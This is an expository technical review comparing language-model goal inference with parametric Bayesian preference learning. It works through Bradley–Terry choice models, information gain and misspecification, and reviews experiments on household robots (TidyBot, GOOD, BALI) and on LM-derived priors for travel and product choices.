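# Language-model goal inference compared with parametric preference learning: the experimental evidence

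## The two kinds of preference learner being compared

Preference learning in machine learning estimates what a person wants from what the person chooses or says. Its classic setting is the assistance problem, in which a helper acts for someone whose goal it has to infer. For example, a grocery agent fills a basket for a shopper, or a household robot clears a table, and the person knows what a good result would be but the machine at first does not. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled this problem as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human can observe, so both gain when the robot learns θ, and the human has a reason to help it. They proved that at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief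 about θ, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible value of θ.

A belief ranges over a list of possible values, called the learner's hypothesis space, which contains the goals or preferences the learner can consider. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), small-scale studies of such games gave the robot around ten candidate values or fewer, in small gridworlds with goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. A designer can specify a far larger set if it has some structure (*AssistanceZero* itself works with about 10^400 values), but must still specify it in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that real conversations do not allow this. Its example is a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and mentions only after a question that it must contain no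 dairy.

The experiments compare two ways of filling the hypothesis space. The older one uses a list of features with unknown weights. The newer one uses a language model (LM), a neural network trained to predict text, for all or part of the task.

### The parametric learner

The designer of a parametric preference learner first chooses a feature function φ, which turns an option x into a list of numbers, such as a flight's price, duration and number of stops. The learner represents a user by a list of weights θ, one for each feature, and scores an option by its linear utility θ·φ(x), the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. These weights are all the learner can find out about a user.

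People do not always pick the option with the higher score, so the learner also needs a model of noisy choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It sets the probability of choosing a over b to

σ(θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Doubling all the weights therefore does not change the user's ranking of the options, but it makes the user choose the higher-scoring option more consistently. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so a feature with the same value in a and b has no effect. For menus of three or more options, *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses the multinomial logit, in which each option's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of those exponentials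 over the whole menu. With two options, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Learning is then a matter of Bayes' rule. The learner begins with a prior p(θ), its belief about the user before the first answer. When the user gives answer y to question q, the learner computes

p(θ | y, q) ∝ p(y | q, θ) · p(θ),

with the Bradley–Terry probability as the first factor on the right. Weights that made the answer likely gain, the others lose, and the result (the posterior) serves as the prior for the next question. To forecast a new choice the learner averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the whole posterior, a quantity that Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, introduce under its standard name, the posterior predictive distribution. At the cold start, before the user has made any observed choice, the posterior simply is the prior.

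That leaves the choice of question. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits: a fair coin has 1 bit, four equally likely users have 2. The expected information gain of a question is the average drop in entropy that it is expected to bring,

EIG(q) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | y, q)],

and the learner asks whichever question has the most. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, rewrite the same quantity as the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the user's own uncertainty when answering. The second term matters in practice. Suppose a robot wants to know how fast it should move, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the range neatly in half, and no human can answer it. An older criterion called volume removal goes for such questions, and Bıyık and colleagues show that one of its global optima is to offer the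 user two identical options. Expected information gain gives that question a value of zero.

Robotics still uses these methods. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) models answers with Bradley–Terry and selects questions that maximise expected information gain, which appears in the paper as mutual information.

### One question about two articles

For example, a news site might describe its articles by two features, science and sport. A science article has φ = (1, 0) and a sports article has φ = (0, 1). The learner starts with four possible users, all equally likely. It offers one article of each kind, and the user picks the science article.

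| Weights (science, sport) | Prior | Probability of picking science | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.25 | σ(2) = 0.88 | 0.54 |
| (0, 2) | 0.25 | σ(−2) = 0.12 | 0.07 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | σ(0) = 0.50 | 0.31 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.25 | σ(−2) = 0.12 | 0.07 |

Because the priors are equal, each entry in the last column is the entry in the third column divided by that column's sum, 1.62. The science fan is now the most probable user, but the learner still assigns nearly a third of the probability to the user who likes both subjects equally. Its predicted probability that the user would pick science if offered the same choice again is 0.65, up from 0.40 before the answer. If it had considered only the most probable user, the prediction would have been 0.88.

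The answer to the question was expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about which of the four users it had by about 0.33 bits. Before the answer, the learner gave "science" a probability of 0.40, so its uncertainty about the answer was 0.974 bits. If it had known the user, the remaining uncertainty would have been 0.527 bits for each of the three users who are fairly sure of their answer and 1 bit for the fourth, who is equally likely to give either one. These average 0.645 bits, and subtracting that from 0.974 gives the expected reduction of 0.33. The actual answer, "science", removed 0.44 bits, while "sport" would have removed only 0.25.

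This question also cannot distinguish two of the users in the table, however often the learner asks it. The sports fan (0, 2) and the user who dislikes science (−1, 1) have the same gap between their two scores, so they are equally likely to pick either article. Asking them to choose between a science article and a cookery article, with φ = (0, 0), would separate them, since the sports fan would pick science half the time and the other user only 27% of the time. But it is a weaker opening question, providing about 0.17 bits of information.

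Now suppose the user cares only about length and always takes the shorter article. The learner can't discover this from any answer, because φ omits length. It represents two science articles of 300 and 3,000 words identically, and predicts an even chance between them for every value of θ. If length is unrelated to subject, this user will pick science about half the time. After ten answers, five each way, the learner assigns 96% probability to (1, 1), a user who likes science and sport equally. If the site's sports articles happen to be shorter, the learner will instead infer that the user prefers sport, and its predictions will be good until one of the options is a long match report.

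Misspecification means that the user's real goal lies outside the learner's hypothesis space. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes an example in which a person pushes a robot arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot's list of things a person might care about does not include distance to the table. Keeping a full probability distribution over goals does not help, because the robot treats the push as evidence about which of its hypotheses is right, without allowing for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

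### Eliciting preferences with a language model

LM elicitation does not use φ. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), a language model receives a short description of the domain and the transcript so far, and is instructed to ask the user an informative question. This can be an open question about hobbies, a yes-or-no question about a topic, or an invented example for the user to judge. The user replies in free text, and the exchange continues until time runs out. A language model then receives the finished transcript and a new item, and outputs the probability, from 0 to 1, that this user would say yes to the item.

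Li and colleagues describe LM elicitation as both interactive and free-form, unlike prompting and active learning, which came before it. Users writing a prompt can say anything, but they get no follow-up questions. In active learning, the program chooses each question based on earlier answers, but it can only ask for labels on examples.

A reader who wants short articles can now say so, and the remark goes into the transcript, whereas a parametric learner would have had no parameter for it. The remark helps only if the language model asks a question that prompts it and then gives it the right weight against everything else the user said, and no formula guarantees either. The language model also still has a hypothesis space, which is implicit in what the network learned from its training text. Nobody can list that space, so nobody can check in advance whether a given user falls outside it.

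### Five parts, and what a language model can replace

Described at this level, both kinds of learner do the same five jobs.

| Part | Parametric learner | Language model in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate goals or features | A designer writes φ, and every θ is a candidate | The LM lists features, or writes goals out in words |
| Prior | Uninformed, or fitted to earlier users' choices | The LM states what such a user probably wants |
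| Question choice | Highest expected information gain | The LM writes the next question from the transcript |
| Belief update | Bayes' rule with Bradley–Terry | The LM rereads the transcript, or judges which goal fits it better |
| Prediction | Bradley–Terry averaged over the posterior | The LM predicts the choice from the transcript |

A language model can take over any one row without changing the other four. In Agentic-Priors, it supplies only the prior. It states how many Swiss francs a traveller choosing between train and car would pay to save an hour. A fixed formula converts that amount into a weight on travel time, which a Bayesian learner uses as its starting point. In Ma and colleagues' method, the language model does more. After each round of dialogue, it adds some candidate goals and drops others, then compares sets of goals in pairs and judges which set is likelier given what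 the user said. Ordinary code counts the wins and losses to estimate each set's win rate. The result resembles a posterior, but the method does not use Bayes' rule with an explicit choice model, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that it is optimal or that it converges.

Hybrid methods like these use a language model for some parts and an explicit probabilistic model for the others. A common example is OPEN, from *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024). Its language model names the features, ranks them and phrases the questions, while a Bayesian model decides what to ask and maintains the weights. Even a clearly parametric learner may use a text network. *From Weights to Words* (2026), for example, uses standard linear utility and Bradley–Terry, with a frozen language encoder as φ.

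With five parts and two ways of filling each, there are 32 possible designs, and only two are pure, meaning that all five parts are filled the same way. "Language model against parametric learner" can therefore describe several different experiments. If a study compares the two pure designs, all five parts change at once, and the scores don't show which changes mattered. A study that changes only one part can attribute the difference in scores to that part, though the result may not hold when the other four parts are filled differently.

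The parts are not fully separable, though. Bradley–Terry can assign a probability to "the user picks a", but not to a reply like "I mostly read on the train, so nothing too long". A learner that asks open questions therefore also needs a language model for the update, or at least to translate the reply into something the formula accepts. A hybrid also keeps the weaknesses of the parts it uses. If a language model lists ten features for news articles and omits length, the Bayesian half cannot represent a preference about length, just as it couldn't if a person had left length off the list.

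### When the Bayesian learner is an upper bound

Experimenters sometimes put a Bayesian learner into a comparison as the ceiling, the score that no other method can beat. A short theorem justifies this under certain conditions. Let log loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what the user actually chose, so that confident mistakes cost a lot. Suppose that users really do come from the learner's prior and really do choose by its choice model. Write π for the posterior predictive forecast and r for any other forecast from the same answers. Then, as *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2026) proves in a few lines,

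expected log loss of r − expected log loss of π = E[KL(π ‖ r)] ≥ 0.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. The argument is the same whether r comes from a rival formula or a very large language model. It also applies to accuracy as well as log loss, because a decision-maker with the right posterior can do no better than to choose the option with the smallest expected loss under it. Sosa and colleagues derive this rule from the axioms of rational choice.

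The bound holds only on average over users, so a program that always guesses "science" will beat the Bayesian learner on science fans. It also assumes that both learners have the same evidence, and an LM that has read the user's age and occupation has more. Finally, it applies to prediction from a given set of answers. Finding the best sequence of questions is a separate problem, which Bıyık and colleagues describe as NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. In practice, learners pick one question at a time. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this method can come within any chosen margin of the information gained from the best sequence, provided it asks more questions.

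The most important condition is that the hypothesis space and the choice model are correct. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, meet this condition by design in a flight-booking task, where every simulated user has one of 624 known sets of preferences. For web shopping, they found the space of preferences too large and too hard to specify for a Bayesian assistant of this kind.

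Without that condition the inequality no longer applies, and more data can make the learner's forecasts worse, as the four-user news site shows. Suppose a fifth user, with weights of about (1.2, 0.35), picks science over sport seven times in ten. After ten answers in that proportion, the learner splits its probability between (2, 0) and (1, 1) and forecasts science at 0.66, which is close to the true rate. After a hundred, it forecasts 0.51, because it now favours (1, 1), the less bad of two wrong hypotheses, at odds of about 29 to 1. A program that split its probability evenly between those two users and ignored all further answers would have forecast 0.69, which is more accurate. A learner free to set any weights would find this user's weights, but it would still fail to model the user who chooses articles by length.

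*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that, in general, the posterior of a misspecified model concentrates around the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. That hypothesis can still be a poor one, and under some scoring rules the posterior does not settle on the best hypothesis in the model. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* constructs learning problems in which a Bayesian classifier's error stays above the lowest achievable error however much data it receives. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) proves that a learner who departs from Bayes' rule can outperform one who follows it when the model is misspecified. A language model can therefore outperform a Bayesian learner in tests on real people without contradicting any theorem, and even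 when it does worse, the Bayesian learner may itself be mediocre.

Bobu and colleagues propose a way for the learner to notice that it is misspecified. They multiply the scores by an unknown, β, which measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the model, and infer β together with θ. At β = 0 the person appears to act at random. If no θ explains the input well, belief shifts towards low values of β, and the robot can treat the input with caution. Bobu and colleagues concede that a robot may still explain a person's input tolerably well with the hypotheses it has, and so mistake a missing feature for a little noise. The reader who goes by length is such a case. User (1, 1) is equally likely to pick science or sport at every value of β, so the reader's evenly split answers fit that user perfectly and β need not fall. A choice between science and cookery would expose the problem, because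 user (1, 1) should pick science 73% of the time and the reader who goes by length will pick it about half the time.

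## Where the candidate goals come from in household tasks

A household robot's hypothesis space is a list of things the person might want, such as where each object belongs or which dish the ingredients on the counter are for. Homes vary too much for a designer to write a good list in advance, so several robotics groups have used a language model to generate one. The first of these systems generated a single rule for each user. Later ones keep several candidate goals and revise the list while the user talks or works.

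### One written rule per user

TidyBot (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) is a robot that picks up objects from the floor and puts them away. A language model was given four to ten examples of where one person keeps things, such as a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer and two dark shirts in the closet. The model summarised the examples as a rule (light clothes in the drawer, dark clothes in the closet), then used only that rule to decide where new objects should go. Earlier ways of personalising a tidying robot needed data from many other people. Collaborative filtering, for example, predicts a user's choices from those of similar users.

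Wu and colleagues tested TidyBot on 96 written scenarios containing 672 new objects. It reached 91.2% accuracy with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. The competing methods put each new object wherever the most similar known object had gone. They scored 67.5% with similarity measured by WordNet, a hand-built taxonomy of words, 77.8% with RoBERTa and 83.7% with CLIP. RoBERTa and CLIP are neural networks that turn words into lists of numbers. All three methods use the same measure of similarity for every user, so they cannot account for whether a particular user sorts clothes by colour, season or type.

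When the same language model placed the new objects directly from the examples, without first writing a rule, accuracy fell to 78.5%. When a person wrote the rule and the language model only applied it, accuracy rose to 97.5%. TidyBot had fallen 8.8 points short of 100%, so about 6 of those points came from the rules it wrote and the rest from applying them. Older language models did worse, partly because they often wrote rules that just listed the objects in the examples; text-davinci-002 scored 75.7%.

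Forty people from the researchers' institutions also compared TidyBot's placements with CLIP's. They preferred TidyBot's 47% of the time and CLIP's 19%, and otherwise had no preference. They judged which placements better fitted the examples in a scenario, rather than where they would put things at home. The study did not include a Bayesian learner with a fixed list of goals, and TidyBot cannot represent uncertainty about a user's preferences because it commits to one rule.

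Real people are less orderly than the users in those scenarios. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected 432 arrangements from 72 online workers, each of whom arranged six sets of objects in one pantry, fridge, bathroom cabinet, dresser or display shelf. They compared some of the fridges with those of two invented users who followed TidyBot-style rules. The workers' arrangements varied more from one occasion to the next, and the workers differed from each other in less regular ways. A rule that sends each kind of object to one place cannot express, for example, that someone might put the peanut butter on any of several shelves but like it best beside the bread.

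Ramachandruni and Chernova's system, ContextSortLM, has a language model record several acceptable places for an object and then choose between them based on what is already on the shelves. They compared it with a version of TidyBot and several other systems. Two of these, collaborative filtering and a neural network called NeatNet, learn numerical descriptions of users from many people's arrangements, so they are the closest in the study to parametric learners. ContextSortLM reproduced users' own arrangements best, and 108 online raters ranked it in the top two for all three types of furniture.

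Some of that advantage came from using more information, since systems that used both past arrangements and the current shelves generally did better than systems that used only one. APRICOT, another language-model system, is a fairer comparison because it also uses both, though it writes the user's preferences as a single description. ContextSortLM reproduced arrangements better than APRICOT too, but the benchmark ran APRICOT without the questions it normally asks users to settle what they prefer. This study didn't include a Bayesian learner over a fixed list either.

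### A list that grows during the conversation

GOOD, short for "Goals from Open-ended Dialogue", weighs a robot's candidate goals against each other. Its first version, which appeared in 2024 and is described in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), does this with Bayes' rule, using a language model in place of the Bradley–Terry model. The language model plays a person who wants each candidate goal in turn. The probability it gives to the user's actual words in each role serves as the likelihood of that goal.

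Suppose the list contains "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", with equal priors, and the user says "I'd like something refreshing". The language model might give this sentence a probability of 0.002 in the role of someone who wants cocoa and 0.001 in the role of someone who wants noodles. Bayes' rule then gives cocoa a posterior of 67%, even though neither goal fits. To catch such cases, Ma and colleagues added a third role, a person with no stated goal, called the "Unspecified Goal". If the sentence has a probability of 0.012 in that role, the three posteriors become 13%, 7% and 80%. Whenever the Unspecified Goal has the highest posterior, the program has the language model propose new goals. Similarly, in Bobu and colleagues' work, a low β indicated that none of the robot's hypotheses explained a push.

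This version of GOOD was tested once on each of ten shopping profiles and five robot profiles, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. Human raters scored it significantly higher than a version that kept the goal list but had a language model name the most likely goal. Their scores did not differ significantly between GOOD and an agent that had no goal list and worked from the whole conversation. A language-model judge preferred GOOD to that agent for shopping, but not for the robot.

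The role-playing method needs the language model's probabilities for words it did not write, so Ma and colleagues could only use open models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The later version of GOOD only needs a language model that can answer questions, and its latest revision uses models from 2026. Each candidate in this version is a set of goals rather than a single goal.

1. The language model reads the conversation and the current sets, and writes several new ones with up to eight entries each. These can include things that the user has not mentioned but might want.
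2. A second prompt removes sets that are irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive. Sets that keep losing comparisons also go.
3. The program samples 30% of all possible pairs of sets, and the language model judges which set in each pair better represents what the user wants. The winner gets two win points and the loser two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one loss point.
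4. The program turns each set's points into a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a success rate. With w win points and l loss points, the estimated rate is (w + 1) / (w + l + 2), and its variance shrinks as comparisons accumulate.
5. The agent may act on any set with a rate of at least 0.85 and a variance of at most 0.02. The other sets suggest what to ask about next.

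A set with three outright wins and no losses qualifies, with a rate of 0.875 and a variance of about 0.012. Two wins and no losses give a rate of 0.83, which is not enough. A set with one outright loss needs eight wins to qualify. With ten sets on the list, each is in an average of between two and three comparisons per round, so a set often cannot qualify in one round.

A set's rate measures how well it does against the other sets on the list, not the probability that it is what the user wants. The rates need not add up to one, and a mediocre set can qualify if the others are poor. This is less likely because the language model can mark both sets in a pair as unlikely, and the list always includes a placeholder for "something else".

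Ma and colleagues tested the later version on ten grocery shoppers, ten users of a robot in AI2-THOR (a simulated home) and fifteen programming tasks. GPT-4o-mini again played the users, with instructions not to reveal their preferences quickly. One shopper is allergic to nuts and likes lemon drizzle cake. Another chooses dinner by tarot reading, which few designers would think to include in a list of grocery features. The two baselines were language-model agents without a goal list. One received the full conversation and the other received a summary. A language-model judge scored the results, and in every domain at least one configuration of GOOD was competitive with or better than the baselines.

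This support is weaker than it sounds because GOOD was tested in seven configurations and each baseline in only one, which gave GOOD more chances to do well. GOOD usually had more rounds of conversation with the user too, and the extra information may explain some of its advantage. Ma and colleagues also collected human ratings for a smaller set of runs, all on the older gpt-4.1-mini.

| Human rating | Full conversation, no goal list | Goal list, LM names the likeliest set | Goal list with Beta scores |
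|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery carts | 65% | 77% | 75% |
| Robot actions | 44% | 62% | 63% |

Here, unlike in the first version, people rated the agents with a goal list more highly. But the Beta scores made no clear difference to people's ratings, given standard errors of around two points. On the robot tasks, the language-model judge's ratings were much higher for the version with Beta scores (76%) than for the simpler one (48%). Ma and colleagues report correlations of 0.99 and 0.85 between human and language-model ratings, but each is based on only three pairs of averages, one per method.

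The experiments show that writing goals down can help a language-model agent. But they didn't compare either version of GOOD with a Bayesian learner that uses a fixed list of goals, so they leave open whether an open list is better than one a designer wrote.

### Open and closed lists in the same kitchen

A cooking task comes closest to that comparison. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (December 2025), Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues presented BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference), in which a robot and a person take turns preparing a meal. The person says something vague, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and starts fetching ingredients. A language model then proposes dishes that fit both the words and the actions, and scores each one. The robot plans a few moves ahead, choosing actions that would be useful for the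 plausible dishes, so it might boil water if most of them need it.

BALI also decides when to interrupt with a question. It asks if

H(g) > C · log n,

where H(g) is the entropy of its belief about the dish, n is the number of plausible dishes and C is the cost of interrupting. Since log n is the highest entropy that n dishes can have, C acts as a threshold on the fraction of the maximum uncertainty. With four equally likely dishes this fraction is 1. If one dish has a probability of 0.85 and the other three have 0.05 each, it is 0.42, so a robot with C at one half would ask in the first case but not in the second. C is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which prevents the robot from asking again straight away.

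BALI chooses its questions using a rough form of expected information gain. For example, if the plausible dishes are oatmeal and a fruit parfait, "Warm or chilled?" is a good question because the answer would tell them apart. BALI uses a language model to relate answers to dishes, and it treats all answers as equally likely, even when it already rates oatmeal as much more likely.

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated interactions in which the person made one of 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies or parfaits. The robot had all 30 recipes in the closed condition but did not know them in the open condition. The table shows the share of time steps at which the robot's first guess was right and the average number of unnecessary steps it added. Where they report results separately by model size, the language-model rows use the results for Phi-4-mini, a small model.

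| Method | First guess right, open | First guess right, closed | Extra steps, open | Extra steps, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 56.4% | 53.5% | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| GOOD, first version | 56.7% | 49.1% | 13.4 | 5.0 |
| Actions alone | 49.8% | not stated | 11.8 | 2.1 |
| BALI, no questions | 57.5% | 62.5% | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| BALI with questions | 75.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 | 1.6 |

In the open condition, the first guess from BALI without questions was right only slightly more often than that of GOOD or the language model alone, but its top three guesses included the right dish 98% of the time, compared with 90% for GOOD and 87% for the language model. It also added far fewer unnecessary steps, partly because it plans ahead. Ghose and colleagues' implementation of GOOD turned the most likely goal into the next action and took no account of what the person had done. The comparison therefore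 reflects BALI as a whole more than its method of inferring goals.

Questions had a larger effect on the first guess. The robot asked an average of 1.94 questions per interaction, and its accuracy rose from 57.5% to 75.2%, or to 78.9% with the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A known list of candidate goals reduced extra steps for every method, often by more than half. Without a list, the best result was 3.1 extra steps, from BALI with questions and the larger model. With one, the method that used only the person's actions as evidence added 2.1, although it also had a bank of ways to make each recipe. When Ghose and colleagues gave BALI a similar bank and a classifier trained on 300,000 action sequences, its first guess was right 95% of the time, and it added no extra steps while asking only 1.23 questions per interaction.

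BALI with questions, however, had a higher first-guess accuracy in the open condition than with the plain list of 30 recipes, 75% against 64%. This is probably because the two conditions count correct guesses differently, since knowing the possible answers is unlikely to make guessing harder. A free-text guess has to be matched to a recipe, and the main text of the paper gives no rule for doing so. The open-condition figures are also inconsistent with each other. Ghose and colleagues report that the last wrong guess came, on average, 6–7% of the way through the interaction. If every later guess was right, accuracy should be at least 93%. The extra steps don't depend on how guesses are matched to recipes, so they are the safer basis for comparing the two conditions.

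The closed version of GOOD is the only Bayesian learner over a fixed goal list in any of these studies. It applied Bayes' rule to 30 recipes, using likelihoods from a language model. Its first guess was right 49% of the time, less often than the language model alone. This is a poor test of the Bayesian approach because the learner ignored the person's actions, which would have been the most helpful evidence. A better test would use an explicit model of how someone making each recipe behaves, as inverse planning does in gridworlds.

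Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI on a real robot arm, in three trials with members of their research group. One participant asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables that could go in several dishes. The robot asked whether the food would go in the pan or the bowl, and then correctly inferred that the goal was a salad, though the participant marked one of its actions as a mistake. Each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute.

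### Goals that the language model never proposes

An open list is meant to cover wishes that no designer foresaw, but a program can only weigh the goals currently on its list. In the first version of GOOD, Bayes' rule divides all the probability among those goals, so a goal that the language model has not proposed gets none. In the later version, such a goal is not compared with the others and cannot receive points. An open list is therefore as vulnerable to misspecification at any given moment as a closed one, but the missing goal can still be added later.

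Ma and colleagues measured how much the candidate list matters with 30 multiple-choice questions, treating the possible answers as goals. First they gave each method 20 candidates, which always included the right answer in four wordings. Pairwise comparison ranked a right answer first every time, while a language model prompted to name the most likely candidate chose a right answer about 60% of the time. Then a language model wrote ten candidates for each question, with no guarantee that the right answer was among them. Pairwise comparison fell to 33%. The other ways of ranking candidates scored between 27% and 34%, and a language model that answered the questions directly, without a list, scored 37%.

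If pairwise comparison still always picked the right answer when it was available, the language model proposed that answer for only a third of the questions, and better ranking could not have helped with the rest. This is only an estimate, because the generated candidates may also have been harder to tell apart. A newer model did no better when asked to name the likeliest candidate. gpt-5.4-mini scored 32% and gpt-4.1-mini 34%, though both are small models. The questions also each had one correct answer, whereas in a conversation a user can correct a bad guess.

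BALI's results suggest that proposals are much better when the goals are ordinary. Its top three guesses nearly always included the right dish, but dishes like pasta and oatmeal are easy for a language model to propose. An open list of goals is most useful for a person with unusual wishes, which a language model is least likely to propose unprompted.

The Unspecified Goal helps only if the user says something that the listed goals explain badly. Suppose the shopper in Ma and colleagues' example, who wants a vanilla cake for twelve, has not yet mentioned avoiding dairy. If "vanilla cake" is on the list, it explains everything the shopper has said, so the probability of the Unspecified Goal stays low and the program does not look for other goals. Ma and colleagues found that adding the Unspecified Goal reduced accuracy only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.2%, when the right answer was on the list.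 That test did not include lists without the right answer, which the Unspecified Goal is meant to handle.

The later version proposes new sets after every round, so it doesn't have to wait for this signal. The language model could guess that the cake should be dairy-free, but it would then have to compare "vanilla cake" with "dairy-free vanilla cake" before dairy had come up in the conversation, and it could reasonably prefer the first. In practice the shopper has to mention dairy, either unprompted or in response to a question from the agent.

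Ghose and colleagues' closed list always contained the true recipe, so their results show how much a correct list helps but don't measure the harm from an incomplete one. A direct test of open against closed lists would be to remove the true recipe from BALI's list of 30 and see whether the open method then did better.

Average scores can also hide a serious omission. In Ma and colleagues' grocery test, avoiding forbidden items counts for 30% of the score, and a cart with one forbidden item still gets 3 out of 10 on that part. If the agent gave the shopper with the nut allergy all the right ingredients and a bag of almonds, it would still score about 8 out of 10.

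## Language models as a source of prior beliefs about a user

A learner that has its list of features still needs a prior over the weights, and at the cold start the prior is all it has. The uninformed prior centres every weight on zero, so it treats a traveller as equally likely to enjoy high fares and to dislike them. If other people have already made similar choices, a designer can do much better with a hierarchical Bayes model. This model assumes that every user's weights come from one shared distribution,

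θ_i ~ N(μ, Σ),

and estimates μ and Σ from everyone's choices together. The mean μ describes a typical user. The covariance Σ describes how much users differ on each feature and which preferences go together, such as whether people who mind high prices also mind waiting less. A new user starts from this distribution, which can also help a learner decide what to ask. A new product or service has no earlier users, however, so several groups have tried to get the prior from a language model instead.

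*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) asks a language model for the weights directly. It predicts medical outcomes rather than preferences, but its method applies to any linear model. The language model receives 100 paraphrases of the same task description. For each one, it gives a best guess of every weight and a standard deviation around that guess, and a mixture of the 100 resulting normal distributions becomes the prior. One experiment used a private dataset of sensor readings from the homes of 78 people with dementia to detect urinary tract infections. With the language model's prior, about 15 labelled examples were enough to match the best accuracy reached with an uninformed prior, and this accuracy was reached 220 days earlier in the study. For heart disease, however, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is the same as the uninformed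 prior.

### From trade-offs to weights

It is awkward to ask a language model for the weights in a choice model because they have no natural units. A weight of −0.4 on travel time can't be interpreted without knowing how the choice model scales time and how consistently people choose. Agentic-Priors instead has the language model estimate quantities that people write about. For a survey about Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed underground line in Switzerland, Arcanjo and colleagues gave the language model a short profile of a traveller and asked how much the traveller would pay, in Swiss francs, to save an hour. They also asked how much the traveller would pay to take the train instead of Swissmetro, and to take the car instead of Swissmetro, if time and cost were equal.

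Suppose the language model puts an hour at CHF 30 and gives no intrinsic preference between a train and its alternative. The train takes 30 minutes longer and costs CHF 10 less. The extra time is worth CHF 15, so the train is CHF 5 worse overall. Agentic-Priors then divides by the standard deviation of cost across all the options in the survey. If that spread is CHF 20, the difference in utility is

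−(30 × 0.5 − 10) / 20 = −0.25,

and the probability of choosing the train is σ(−0.25), or about 44%. If the language model had also said that this traveller would pay CHF 5 extra just to be on a train, the two options would be level.

Dividing by the cost spread assumes that a price difference of CHF 20 is worth exactly one unit of utility, an assumption that doesn't come from the language model. It implies that a traveller would choose the more expensive of two otherwise identical options 27% of the time. A traveller who chose more consistently might have weights twice as large, and would take the train in the example 38% of the time. The stated trade-offs determine only the ratios between the weights, and Arcanjo and colleagues set the overall size by hand, to the same value for every dataset.

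The converted weights become the mean of a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 for every weight. Arcanjo and colleagues chose this value using 100 other Swissmetro travellers and kept it for all the remaining data.

### Accuracy before the first choice

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven existing datasets, with 100 test users from each. Six are surveys in which people chose between hypothetical options, and the seventh records real trips in London. Their main language model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model from 2025, run without its reasoning mode. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly before it was given any of the user's choices. "Profile" means that the method was given details such as the user's age, income or car ownership.

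| Dataset | Uninformed prior | AutoElicit, profile | LM predicts directly, profile | Agentic-Priors, no profile | Agentic-Priors, profile | Hierarchical Bayes, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 25.8 | 68.5 | 56.7 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 45.7 | 44.1 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.7 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 |
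| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 41.1 | 49.4 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 35.3 | 48.3 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.7 | 56.1 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 |

With profiles, Agentic-Priors was significantly more accurate than the uninformed prior on every dataset, by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains are partly due to a weak baseline, since the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing, which would have scored about 35% on Swissmetro and 25% on the London trips. The uninformed prior averages over imaginary users whose tastes point in random directions. Unlike real travellers, these users often prefer an option with an extreme price or travel time and rarely prefer a middling one. Measured against guessing, the gains on those two datasets are about 27 and 37 points instead of 37 and 40. For electric or petrol cars, the accuracy of Agentic-Priors was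 53.5%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

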